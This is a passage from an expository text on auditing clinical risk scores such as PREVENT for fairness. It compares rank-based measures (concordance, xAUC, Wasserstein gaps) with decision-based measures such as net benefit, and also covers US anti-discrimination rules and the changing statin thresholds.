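Another solution is to give each group a single number that includes comparisons with people outside the group. In *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a measure, the concordance fraction, to test PREVENT. PREVENT is a set of equations that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023 to estimate the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure. It has separate versions for women and men and does not use race as an input. Among 4,759 patients with type 2 diabetes, PREVENT's concordance fraction was 0.55 for Black patients,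 0.56 for White patients and 0.59 for Hispanic patients.

These results need caution. The equation's overall concordance index in the same patients was 0.485, lower than for any of the groups, which is hard to explain if both measures counted the same pairs. It is also surprisingly low compared with the 0.77 that Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) found for each sex among 127,151 patients with complete records, in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*. Yang and colleagues had to convert ten-year risks to three-year risks. Some of their patients also already had cardiovascular disease, which PREVENT was not built for, but leaving them out did not improve the index.

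In August 2026, Wang, Hong and colleagues published a much larger test in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. They proposed a group-level concordance index and a group-level AUC, which both measure how often the score orders a pair of patients correctly when at least one of them belongs to the group. They applied both metrics to PREVENT using American health records. The test set had 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 (1.8%) had a heart attack, stroke or related event during an average follow-up of about seven years.

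| | Concordance index, within group | Concordance index, group-level | AUC, within group | AUC, group-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

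The within-group figures suggest that PREVENT works about equally well for every racial and ethnic group and less well for people with public insurance. The group-level figures show differences that the within-group figures miss. The concordance index differs between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients by 0.010 when calculated within each group and by 0.066 at group level. For privately insured patients, the index is 0.787 within the group, which is 0.104 higher than for publicly insured patients, and 0.816 at group level, which is 0.186 higher.

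### Why the two indices point in opposite directions

Among the groups in the table, publicly insured patients have the lowest group-level concordance index for PREVENT but the highest group-level AUC. Hispanic and Asian patients show the reverse, with the highest concordance indices and the lowest AUCs. Wang, Hong and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical" and interpret each separately. They take the low concordance index for publicly insured patients to mean that the equation ranks them less well against others, and the high AUC to mean that it distinguishes cases from non-cases more effectively when these patients are involved.

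The two interpretations can't both be right, because the two indices should cover nearly the same pairs. The test set contains about 479 million pairs of one case and one non-case. The concordance index leaves out pairs in which the non-case's records end before the case's event, and adds only about 4 million pairs of two cases. The within-group columns confirm that these changes matter little, since they differ by only 0.007 for public insurance, while the group-level columns differ by 0.195.

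Most likely, each calculation counted only one side of the pairs. Kallus and Zhou's one-sided versions produce this kind of reversal. In the worked example, group A's scores run high, so its cases outrank 90% of all non-cases, but only 70% of all cases outrank its non-cases. For group B, the figures are 70% and 90%.

Publicly insured Americans include most people over 65 and many with low incomes, so their scores probably run high. Their group-level AUC of 0.825 looks like a figure for cases, and their group-level concordance index of 0.630 looks like a figure for non-cases. Hispanic, Asian and privately insured patients fit the same explanation if their scores run low. This is an inference from the published figures, but someone could check it using the code the researchers have released.

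If equal need should mean equal rank, the two indices agree after all. PREVENT tends to rank publicly insured patients high and Hispanic and Asian patients low. An Asian patient who will have a heart attack outranks a random person who won't about 71% of the time, compared with about 79% for a Black or White patient.

However, the index as the researchers define it would then hide most of this. It includes pairs in which the group's patient is the case and pairs in which that patient is the non-case, so the two directions partly cancel. If events are as common among Hispanic patients as among others, blending their 0.710 and 0.841 gives about 0.78, almost the same as the within-group figure. In the worked example the two directions cancel completely, because every comparison between the groups counts towards both groups' figures, and each group gets 0.84.

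Wang, Hong and colleagues present this symmetry as an advantage, because it makes the index simpler. But the direction of the errors determines who waits longer, so a single number that ignores it is a poor measure of fairness in a queue. Kallus and Zhou's version for cases also gives one number per group, but it preserves the direction of the errors.

The test's relevance is also open to question, because doctors mostly use PREVENT to decide on treatment at fixed levels of risk, and giving one patient a statin does not deprive another of one. Wang, Hong and colleagues reply that the same thresholds apply to everyone, so what counts as high risk depends on the whole population. It does if the threshold is set at the riskiest tenth of patients, but not if it is set at a ten-year risk of 5%. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues accept that gaps in cross-group ranking may matter less than calibration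 or error rates when treatment is widely available.

For PREVENT, calibration is the more pressing concern. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* reports that validation studies in several health systems found that the equations underestimated risk, most severely among patients who were uninsured, Black or on Medicaid. Such errors can leave people below the treatment threshold, but no ranking index can measure them directly. The figures in all four columns of the table are nearly identical for Black and White patients, so a health system that relied on those figures would have no warning of the problem. AJMC (2026), a managed-care news site, quotes Hong and colleagues' advice to check calibration in each subgroup before using the equations, particularly where fixed thresholds guide treatment.

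### The average gap over every cut-off

An xAUC summarises a whole ranking in one figure, so errors in different parts of the ranking can cancel out. Suppose non-cases in two groups have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. All the cases in group C score 0.7, while half of those in group D score 0.5 and the other half 0.9. Every AUC and xAUC is then 0.70. But with a cut-off of 0.6, a clinic would select all of group C's cases and half of group D's. With a cut-off of 0.8, it would select none of group C's cases and half of group D's.

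Becker and colleagues, who work for the German credit bureau SCHUFA, measure such gaps directly. A lender may use a credit score to set an interest rate, or one company may produce the score and another make the decisions, so there is often no single cut-off to examine. They therefore calculate the difference in error rates between two groups at every possible cut-off, ignore its sign, and take the average. For sensitivity, with scores from 0 to 1, this is

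∫ |sensitivity in a at t − sensitivity in b at t| dt

The average gap in sensitivity between two groups, taken across all cut-offs, equals the Wasserstein distance between the scores of the two groups' cases. If each group's distribution of scores were a heap of earth, this distance would be the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves. A distance of zero means that sensitivity is the same in both groups at every cut-off. The same calculation for non-cases gives the average gap in false positive rates. If both distances are zero, the score satisfies separation.

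For groups C and D the distance is 0.20. Becker and colleagues also divide this distance according to which group is worse off at each cut-off. Cut-offs that favour group C contribute 0.10 and those that favour group D contribute the other 0.10, which is why the xAUCs showed no difference between the groups.

A developer could shrink this measure without helping anyone. In the worked example, the distance between the two groups' cases is 0.25. If the health board published the square root of each risk, a patient at 0.25 would move to 0.50 and one at 0.81 to 0.90. The queue would stay the same, but the distance would fall to 0.17 because the square root compresses the higher scores, where the gap is widest.

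Becker and colleagues therefore propose a second version based on ranks. It weights each cut-off by how many people have scores near it, rather than equally, which is the same as choosing a person at random and placing the cut-off at that person's score. Rescaling moves people's scores and the cut-offs together, so the result doesn't change. In the example, it stays at 0.25 whether the board publishes the risk, its square root or any other number that keeps people in the same order.

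The rank-based version allows comparison of scores on different scales, such as a percentage and a points total, but it still averages over cut-offs that no clinic would use. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, so 97% of the weight falls on distinctions among patients it would not have selected automatically.

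### Unfair, or only a difference in base rates?

The worked example makes a hard test for this view because nothing is wrong with the score. It equals every patient's true risk, and its AUC is 0.80 in both groups. A case in group A with a score of r outranks a share 1 − (1 − r)³ of group B's non-cases. Averaging over all of group A's cases gives

xAUC(A, B) = ∫ 3r² × [1 − (1 − r)³] dr = 0.95

Group B's cases, as before, outrank group A's non-cases only half the time, so xAUC(B, A) is 0.50.

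The Wasserstein measure gives a similar result. The sensitivity at a cut-off of t is 1 − t³ in group A and 1 − 3t² + 2t³ in group B, so the gap is 3t² − 3t³, which averages 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 over all cut-offs. At a cut-off chosen at random, the board can expect the share of cases it finds to be 25 percentage points higher in group A than in group B.

Petersen and colleagues, who reject separation as a standard for risk scores, would attribute all this to base rates. On this view, a group B patient with a 30% risk who went into hospital was unlucky, while a group A patient with a 60% risk who stayed at home was lucky. Nobody could have known these outcomes in advance, and the nurses were right to phone the patient at higher risk first.

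A calculation supports this diagnosis. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighting patients so that differences in the groups' makeup don't distort a comparison between them. If the auditor weighted group B's patients until their true risks had the same distribution as group A's, both xAUCs would be 0.80 and the Wasserstein gap would disappear. With a real score, the auditor could match patients only on recorded inputs such as age and blood pressure. Any remaining gap would need another explanation, such as a faulty instrument or an incomplete record.

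Kallus and Zhou accept part of the objection. They note that, when base rates differ, treating an xAUC gap as unjust assumes that what matters is how a random case or non-case from each group fares, regardless of how common cases are in the group. They offer the measure as a way to diagnose possible problems and doubt that adjusting the scores is the obvious remedy. Becker and colleagues use "disparity" instead of "unfairness" because a large gap may have a good justification.

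Such differences are common in real populations. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, followed 361,778 primary care patients and found that the risk of new cardiovascular disease differed significantly by race and ethnicity. A score that estimated those risks correctly would usually have unequal xAUCs.

Defenders of equal rank can answer that the gap is unfair even though the score is accurate. The gap depends on how much the board knows as well as on base rates. If the board knew only each patient's group, it would put all of group A first, and the xAUCs would be 1 and 0. With the true risks they are 0.95 and 0.50, and with perfect foresight both would be 1. So the gap reflects how the harm from the board's ignorance is divided among patients, and in this queue most of it falls on group B's cases. They wait longer because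 they resemble healthier people, through no fault of their own.

Sharing that burden more evenly would not greatly reduce the number of cases reached here. The board could rank each patient by the share of cases in their own group with lower scores. Both xAUCs would then be 0.80. With 1,200 calls, the nurses would phone people in group A whose risk is at least about 0.87 and people in group B whose risk is at least about 0.61. They would reach 344 of group B's cases instead of 104, and 687 of group A's instead of 976, for a total of 1,031 instead of 1,080.

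Some health boards might accept missing 49 more cases in return for equal chances. But they would have to tell a patient in group A with an 85% risk that someone with a 65% risk got the call instead because of the group each belonged to.

The two sides also define need differently. If a call prevents the same proportion of admissions at every level of risk, a patient's expected benefit rises with their risk. Patients at equal risk then have equal need, and the perfect score already ranks them equally. An unequal xAUC counts as unequal treatment of equal need only if need depends on what later happened to the patient.

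That second definition is more convincing for conditions patients already have than for future events. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of a model that helps to decide who should have a colonoscopy. Any tumour is already there when the clinic draws up its list, so two patients with tumours both need the procedure, even if one had a much lower predicted risk. But an emergency admission next winter may depend on a fall that hasn't happened yet. When the nurses make their calls, a patient who will fall has the same claim to their time as an otherwise identical patient who won't.

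## The view that fairness belongs to the decision

An accurate stroke risk score helps a patient only if someone acts on it. People who hold this view therefore audit what doctors do with the score. They take a stated cut-off, such as the 10% risk at which NICE expects English doctors to prescribe a statin, and compare the outcomes of the resulting decisions for each group.

Measures that cover the whole range of a score, such as the AUC, count many errors that don't change anyone's treatment. Suppose one score often confuses patients at 40% risk with patients at 60%, and another often confuses patients at 8% with patients at 12%. Both errors lower the AUC. If a clinic gives a drug to patients whose risk is 10% or higher, the first error doesn't affect treatment, but the second leads the clinic to treat some patients who would be better off without the drug and not treat others who would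 benefit. If the second error is more common among women, they get worse care, and a measure averaged over every possible cut-off will understate the difference.

Checking calibration across all patients can also miss such errors. Foryciarz and colleagues tested a revised version of the Pooled Cohort Equations at 7.5% and 20%, two risk levels at which American guidance then changed its advice on statins. Across all patients, a score of 7.5% matched the real risk almost exactly. But the standard deviation of the error across four groups (Black women, Black men, other women and other men) was 1.8 percentage points at 7.5% and 5.3 points at 20%. The real risk at which the advice changed therefore depended on a patient's group.

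### Equal errors or the greatest benefit

People who audit decisions disagree about what to compare. Some want equal error rates at the cut-off. They argue that two people who will both have a heart attack have the same interest in getting the drug, so their chances of getting it shouldn't depend on their group. Requiring equal sensitivity also gives developers a reason to look for better information. In the earlier example, where a blood test was less informative for group B, a calibrated score with a cut-off of 40% found 125 of group A's 200 cases and none of group B's. A developer who had to equalise those figures would need to find a better test for group B or accept a worse service for group A.

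The other camp wants each group to benefit as much as possible from the decisions, even if error rates differ between groups. To apply this standard, an auditor has to put a value on each kind of error.

### Where the cut-off comes from

Consider a patient with risk r. If the patient would otherwise have the event, treatment brings a benefit B. If not, treatment brings only a harm H, such as side effects. The expected gain from treatment is

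rB − (1 − r)H

This is zero when the risk equals

t = H / (H + B)

so t is the best cut-off. Patients above it gain from treatment on average, and patients below it lose. If missing a case is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, H is 1, B is 9 and the cut-off is 10%.

The same formula gives H/B = t/(1 − t), the odds of the cut-off. Anyone who chooses a cut-off on these grounds therefore also sets how many needless treatments count as much as one missed case. That number is about 12 at a cut-off of 7.5% and four at 20%.

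To find the total gain for a group of N patients, an auditor multiplies the number of true positives (TP) by B and subtracts the number of false positives (FP) multiplied by H. Dividing the result by N and by B gives the net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to treating three cases in every 100 patients and nobody else. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero, and a policy that does more harm than good has a negative net benefit.

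### Two groups and one drug

Suppose a clinic offers a preventive drug to patients whose risk is at least 10%. It has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and its score gives each patient's true risk.

| True risk | Patients in group A | Patients in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 300 | 600 |
| 8% | 200 | 200 |
| 12% | 300 | 100 |
| 30% | 200 | 100 |
| Total cases | 124 | 82 |

The clinic treats 500 people in group A, of whom 96 are cases, and 200 in group B, of whom 42 are cases. If each false positive counts 1/9 as much as a true positive, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 96 − 404/9 = 51.1 in group A and 42 − 158/9 = 24.4 in group B. Sensitivity is 77% in group A but only 51% in group B because risk is distributed differently in the two groups, an effect called inframarginality. The clinic could narrow that gap by changing either group's cut-off.

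| Policy | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Net benefit per 1,000, A | Net benefit per 1,000, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for both groups | 77% | 51% | 51.1 | 24.4 |
| 10% for A, 8% for B | 77% | 71% | 51.1 | 20.0 |
| 20% for A, 10% for B | 48% | 51% | 44.4 | 24.4 |

Lowering group B's cut-off to 8% gives the drug to 16 more cases and to 184 people who didn't need it. If treating one case is worth nine unnecessary treatments, the harm to the 184 outweighs the benefit to the 16. Raising group A's cut-off to 20% takes the drug away from 300 people who would, on average, have gained from it. Both changes bring the groups' sensitivities closer together but leave one group worse off without helping the other.

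The formula for t contains only the benefit and the harm, not the base rate or the spread of risk. So if the drug does members of both groups equal good and equal harm, and a score of 10% means a 10% risk in both, the best cut-off is 10% for both. If needless treatment were twice as harmful in group A, that group's best cut-off would rise to 2/11, or about 18%, and the benefit camp would favour a different cut-off for each group.

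### What miscalibration does to the cut-off

Now suppose the score is only two-thirds of the true risk in group B. Patients with a true risk of 12% score 8%, so the clinic no longer treats them, and group B's net benefit falls from 24.4 to 22.2. A score of 10% now means a true risk of 15% in group B. The clinic is acting as if a missed case in group B were as bad as fewer than six needless treatments, compared with nine in group A, although nobody decided that. The clinic could fix this by treating group B patients from a score of 6.7%, or the developer could correct the score.

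The opposite error would be harder to notice. If the score overstated group B's risks by half, patients whose true risk was 8% would score 12% and get the drug. Sensitivity in group B would rise to 71%, close to group A's 77%, but group B's net benefit would fall to 20.0. An auditor who compared only sensitivities would prefer this faulty score to the accurate one.

Foryciarz and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a model on data from 25,619 people to equalise error rates across four groups at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. At 7.5%, the standard deviation of the groups' false positive rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.822 compared with 0.827 for a model without the constraint. But a score of 7.5% now corresponded to a real risk of about 4%, and a score of 20% to about 44%. The second estimate is imprecise, ranging from 33% to 54%,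 but even 33% is far from 20%. A doctor who followed the guideline would have offered statins to many people at low risk, and would have told some people at very high risk that their risk was moderate.

Recalibrating the unconstrained model for each group made its scores more accurate at a predicted risk of 7.5%, but raised the standard deviation of the groups' false negative rates (the shares of cases missed) from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points.

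### The statin experiments

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of methods on many more patients. They used American insurance records for 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease or statin treatment. The models predicted heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary disease within ten years. The estimated rate of these events ranged from 8.3% among Asian patients to 13.6% among Black patients.

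The researchers first trained a standard model by minimising average prediction error over everyone. They compared it with separate models for each group, models penalised for differences in accuracy between groups, and models trained with extra weight on whichever group had the worst predictions. They also tested five strengths of penalty for unequal error rates.

To calculate net benefit, the researchers had to estimate how much a statin helps. Trials suggest that each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol lowers cardiovascular risk by 22%. The patients' LDL cholesterol averaged 3.01 mmol/L, and a moderate dose lowers it by about 43%, so they estimated that the drug would prevent 27.5% of cardiovascular events. They assumed that this proportion and the harm from taking the drug did not depend on a patient's risk.

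Under these assumptions, treatment is worthwhile if the reduction in risk outweighs the harm. For a patient at 7.5% risk, statins lower the risk by about 2.1 percentage points. A treatment cut-off of 7.5% therefore implies that taking statins for ten years is about as bad as a 2.1% chance of a heart attack or stroke. A cut-off of 20% implies that it is as bad as a 5.5% chance. Patients who mind the side effects more than a given cut-off implies have a higher personal cut-off, whatever their group.

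None of the alternatives consistently produced more net benefit than the ordinary model. Some groups gained slightly from separate models and from one of the methods that favoured the worst-served group. But when the researchers adjusted each model's cut-offs to allow for its miscalibration, no alternative beat the ordinary model in any group, which suggests that the earlier gains came from better calibration at the cut-off.

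A weak penalty for unequal error rates did little harm and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk somewhat in every group. A strong penalty pulled everyone's score towards the average, overstating low risks and understating high ones. Error rates became nearly equal, but net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. Adjusting the cut-offs recovered most of the loss but made the error rates unequal again, by about as much as in the ordinary model or more, which suggests that the strong penalty had equalised them largely by making the risk estimates wrong.

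This is strong evidence against equal error rates as a target for statins, but it depends on two assumptions that Pfohl and colleagues state. The first is that the records are equally accurate for every group. If doctors miss more heart attacks in one group, neither net benefit nor calibration will reveal the mistake. In that case the researchers recommend checking calibration against another outcome that is less prone to the error, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared a cost score with patients' health.

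The second assumption is that everyone above the cut-off can have the treatment. This is reasonable for a cheap pill but not for a team of nurses. If a service has to use a cut-off above the best one, one group may lose more benefit than another. In the clinic above, a shortage that raised both groups' cut-offs to 20% would reduce net benefit per 1,000 patients by 6.7 units in group A and 2.2 in group B. Pfohl and colleagues say that such conflicts call for a process that involves the people affected.

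Another weakness of the data is that about 82% of the patients left the insurance plan, started a statin or died of something else within ten years, so nobody knows whether they would have had an event in that time. The researchers corrected for this by weighting, much as Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues did. To do so, they had to assume that people who left had the same risk as similar people who stayed.

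### Comparing benefit between groups

Net benefit is good for comparing policies within one group, but poor for comparing groups. Group A has more cases than group B, so there is more good to do there, and its higher net benefit (51.1 against 24.4) doesn't show that the clinic serves it better. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does the most harm where the disease is most common.

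Their alternative, subgroup net benefit, starts from the share of the group that would stay well without treatment:

Subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the value of treating a person who would otherwise develop the disease, as a fraction of the value of not being on course to develop it. For a preventive drug, λ is the proportion of events the drug prevents. A group in which nobody has the outcome scores 1, and a group in which everyone has it and nobody is treated scores 0.

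If the drug in the example prevents a quarter of events, group A's figure rises from 876 to 888.8 per 1,000 and group B's from 918 to 924.1. Group A is still worse off, but the gap narrows from 42 to about 35. The clinic has therefore reduced the inequality in health, even though it misses a larger share of cases in group B than in group A.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a model of type 2 diabetes risk built from the records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a research database. Anyone with a predicted five-year risk of 15% or more would be referred to a diet and exercise programme. The researchers used an earlier trial's estimate that such a programme prevents 58% of cases.

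| Subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people | No programme | Programme, using a model that includes ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other ethnicity | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

Every group gained from the model that included ethnicity, and the gap between White and Asian people shrank by 48 units of benefit. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian people. This calibration error reduced their benefit by 32 units, more than half of the 55 they gained when ethnicity was included. The comparison provides weaker evidence about the smaller groups, since only 2.1% of the sample were Asian and 1.6% were Black.

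The researchers also simulated referring a random 5% of people. This narrowed the gap between White and Asian people by 25, but did so by harming both groups. An auditor who looks only at the gap, and not at the level in each group, could therefore approve a policy that makes both groups worse off.

The researchers used their second model to select people for lung cancer scans if their six-year risk was at least 1.5%. People in the most deprived fifth gained the most, 5.0 units per 10,000, and the next fifth gained 2.1. There was no trade-off between groups until the researchers capped scans at 3% of people. They could then set a lower cut-off for the most deprived fifth than for everyone else. Across the best available combinations of cut-offs, the benefit varied by 4.2 units for the most deprived fifth and by 0.8 for the whole population.

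The overall difference, which Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call very small, is small in absolute terms, but so is the programme's total benefit. Given the gains in each fifth, the average benefit of screening without a cap can't have been more than about 2.7 units. The choice between cut-offs could therefore reduce the total by more than a quarter. Some health systems might accept that loss to help the people with the worst health, but they should know how large it is.

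### When capacity sets the cut-off

A service with a fixed number of places and one cut-off for everyone has little left to decide. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, published in February, studied this situation with data on income, criminal reoffending and diabetes. Their method first finds the cut-off that minimises a weighted sum of three things:

α × share of cases missed + β × false positive rate + γ × largest gap in sensitivity between groups

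The weights α, β and γ express how much the service cares about each. The method then finds the lowest cut-off the service has capacity for, and uses the higher of the two cut-offs.

When there were places for 25% of people, capacity determined the cut-off in 80.8% of 9,000 tests. This rose to 98.7% with places for 10% of people and fell to 42.1% with places for 40%. Once capacity determines the cut-off, giving more weight to equality has no effect, because the only options are to leave places empty or find more.

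The 80.8% depends on the weights that Singh and colleagues chose to test, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in hospitals. When they varied the weight on missed cases, capacity determined the cut-off in 32.2% of tests at the lowest weight and in all of them at the highest. In their main comparison, the method without a cap selected 99% of people in all three datasets, so almost any limit would have overridden it.

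Singh and colleagues also report that equalising error rates under the 25% limit worked no better than a lottery. In the diabetes data it found 24% of cases, compared with 43.5% for a single cut-off. But sensitivity can be equalised with a smaller loss. In the earlier example of nurses with 1,200 calls to make, ranking patients within their own group gave both groups a sensitivity of 34% and found 49 fewer cases than a single cut-off. This uses a separate cut-off for each group, which Singh and colleagues exclude because they consider it illegal in many fields, though the American statutes they cite concern employment tests and credit.

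### American law on decision tools

A rule specific to health care, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids health programmes that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability "through the use of patient care decision support tools". It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act.

This wording supports the view that fairness belongs to the decision. The rule concerns how a hospital uses a tool, so one hospital could use a score lawfully while another used the same score to discriminate. A developer's report that the score is calibrated would not establish whether either hospital complied with the rule.

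The rule also creates two continuing duties. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from the use of each one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Most clinical scores include age or sex, so these duties cover many tools. A score built only from bills and diagnoses could fall outside the duties even if it put one group at a disadvantage, but the general ban would still apply to it.

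The rule does not prescribe the steps hospitals must take to identify risk, according to a letter from the civil rights office of HHS, the US health department. Its text also doesn't mention calibration, sensitivity or net benefit, so it leaves open whether hospitals should aim for equal error rates or the greatest benefit. However, a separate cut-off for each race would make treatment depend directly on race, so a hospital would need legal advice before using one.

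The provisions on decision tools took effect on May 1, 2025, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025). In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 Federal Register notice lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and states that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

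Enforcement may still change. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new federal rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin in federally funded programmes. The rule drops disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than another. Title VI and Section 1557 are separate laws, but the change could make it harder to challenge a hospital over unequal results alone.

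### Why the benefit camp still needs calibration

Net benefit can reveal a failure that calibration misses. In the earlier example of two identical districts, the score was calibrated in both but did not use last year's hospital stays in district B. With a cut-off of 40%, net benefit is 66.7 per 1,000 patients in district A and zero in district B, so an auditor would see that residents of district B did not benefit from the score.

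But Petersen and colleagues, who would audit the score first, can reasonably reply that the argument for a single cut-off works only if a score of 10% means a 10% risk in every group. To find out whether a clinic is treating each group at the right level of risk, an auditor has to compare scores with outcomes in each group, which is a calibration check. Pfohl and colleagues accept this and advise developers to concentrate on calibrated models that predict well for every group, which is close to what Petersen and colleagues ask for.

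There is also little sign that developers would do better by training models for the decision directly. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to maximise an approximation of net benefit with models trained in the usual way to give accurate probabilities. Across 72 combinations of dataset and cut-off, drawn from 44 datasets, average net benefit rose from 0.567 to 0.577 for logistic regression and fell from 0.592 to 0.563 for a more flexible method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither difference was statistically significant. Average net benefit hardly changed for boosted trees, the kind of model used to predict delayed discharge in Ontario. The study did not compare groups of patients, but its results suggest that a model with accurate probabilities already supports decisions about as well as one trained for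 a particular cut-off.

The benefit camp needs less from calibration than Petersen and colleagues do. If the score in the two-group example gave 60% to the group B patients whose risk is 30%, the clinic would still treat the same people and the net benefit would be unchanged, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug would be badly misinformed. For a clinic that treats at a threshold of 10%, calibration matters most among patients who score close to 10%. An auditor can check it by comparing the share of these patients in each group who go on to have the event.

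## Whether there is a known cut-off to audit

Checking the patients who score close to 10% makes sense only if doctors treat at 10%. Anyone who audits decisions has to assume that somebody has set a cut-off, that they know what it is, and that it will still apply when the audit ends. Petersen and colleagues argue that these assumptions often fail. Whether they hold is a factual question, and the answer differs from one score to another.

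### The moving statin cut-off

Statins should be the easy case, because guideline writers publish the cut-off. American doctors used to estimate risk with the 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations. In March 2026 the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 guideline, and PREVENT replaced the equations. The new guideline also lowered every threshold of ten-year risk at which its advice changes. EBSCO, a publisher of medical reference works, notes that borderline risk now starts at 3% instead of 5%.

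| Risk category | Starts at (2018, Pooled Cohort Equations) | Starts at (2026, PREVENT) |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 5% | 3% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% | 5% |
| High | 20% | 10% |

The change in cut-off from 7.5% to 5% is smaller than it looks, because the old equations gave higher numbers. Patient Care Online (2026), a news site for doctors, reports that older scores overestimated ten-year risk by about 40% to 50%. If so, an old score of 7.5% meant a real risk of 5.0% to 5.4%, close to the 5% at which doctors should now prescribe. But epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) equates the old 7.5% with 3% on PREVENT, which would make the old numbers two and a half times as high. The ratio probably varies from patient to patient. If it also varies between groups, no single conversion will show which patients are above the new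 cut-off, so an audit of the old equations at 7.5% can't replace an audit of PREVENT at 5%.

Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, describe a second route to treatment in the new guideline. For adults aged 30 to 59 with a ten-year risk below 3%, a statin is still reasonable if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189 mg/dL. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes an analysis of national survey data on 10,383 people, which found that about 16 million Americans in this age group had a high 30-year risk but a low ten-year risk, while only 8 million had a ten-year risk of 3% or more. An auditor who applied only the 3% cut-off would wrongly count those 16 million as excluded by the guideline.

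Scotland, by contrast, changed its cut-off because its risk score had been rescaled. Doctors there estimate cardiovascular risk with a score called ASSIGN, and until 2025 they treated a result of 20% as high. The new version rescaled the score to match current rates of disease but kept the weights of the individual risk factors. Smith (2025), in *Cardiovascular (CVD) Risk Assessment*, a letter from Scotland's chief medical officer, explains that keeping the 20% cut-off would have identified 551,408 fewer people as high-risk. A steering group therefore lowered it to 10%. The group considered the likely impact and noted that 10% matched English guidance and was easy to interpret.

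Rescaling a score hardly affects the order of patients, so an AUC from before the change would still be roughly right, but the old error rates would be useless. The letter also gives a reason not to read too much into a published cut-off. In theory, a 10% cut-off implies that missing one case is as bad as treating nine people needlessly. The Scottish group may have believed that, but it may also have chosen 10% because it was a round number that England already used.

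For a time, Scotland had two cut-offs at once. A Scottish Government circular (2026) tells practices to act on scores over 10% with the new version of ASSIGN and over 20% with the old one. Two patients with identical records could get different advice because their doctors had different software.

### What doctors do at the cut-off

A patient above a cut-off does not necessarily get the treatment. In a survey analysis reported by the American College of Cardiology, 26% of adults who had no cardiovascular disease and took no cholesterol-lowering drug qualified for statin consideration under the 2018 guideline. The report's other figures imply that this was about 43 million people. Some had perhaps never had a cholesterol test, and others may have declined a statin after talking to a doctor. The surveys ran from 2011 to 2020, mostly before the guideline came out. Even so, an auditor who assumed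 that everyone above the cut-off got a statin would be describing what the guideline recommends rather than the treatment patients received.

The care-management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows a similar gap. The hospital picked out the top 3% of scores for enrolment, but only 1.3% of the observations came from enrolled patients. Even if all of those had been in the top 3%, more than half of the top 3% would have stayed outside the programme.

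Some departures from the cut-off are deliberate. Khan and Eaton tell doctors to treat the PREVENT result as a first step. The doctor then considers what the equations omit, such as a family history of early heart disease, and can order a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries if the decision is still uncertain. Two patients with a predicted risk of 4% may therefore properly receive different treatment.

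Prescribing records could settle whether doctors respond to the cut-off or to the score itself. If doctors follow a 10% cut-off, the share of patients on statins should jump between scores of 9.9% and 10.1%. If they respond to the score, the share should rise smoothly, so that a patient at 14% is more likely to be on a statin than one at 11%. A threshold-level audit describes the first practice well. For the second, an auditor would do better to compare treatment rates across groups for patients with equal risk, at several levels of risk.

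### An audit without a cut-off

Scottish general practitioners use SPARRA without a set cut-off. The version that Thoma and colleagues audited has been in use since 2012 and consists of four logistic regressions, one each for frail people aged 75 and over, people with long-term conditions, younger adults with a recent emergency department visit, and children. An adult in both the long-term conditions and emergency department groups gets the higher of the two scores.

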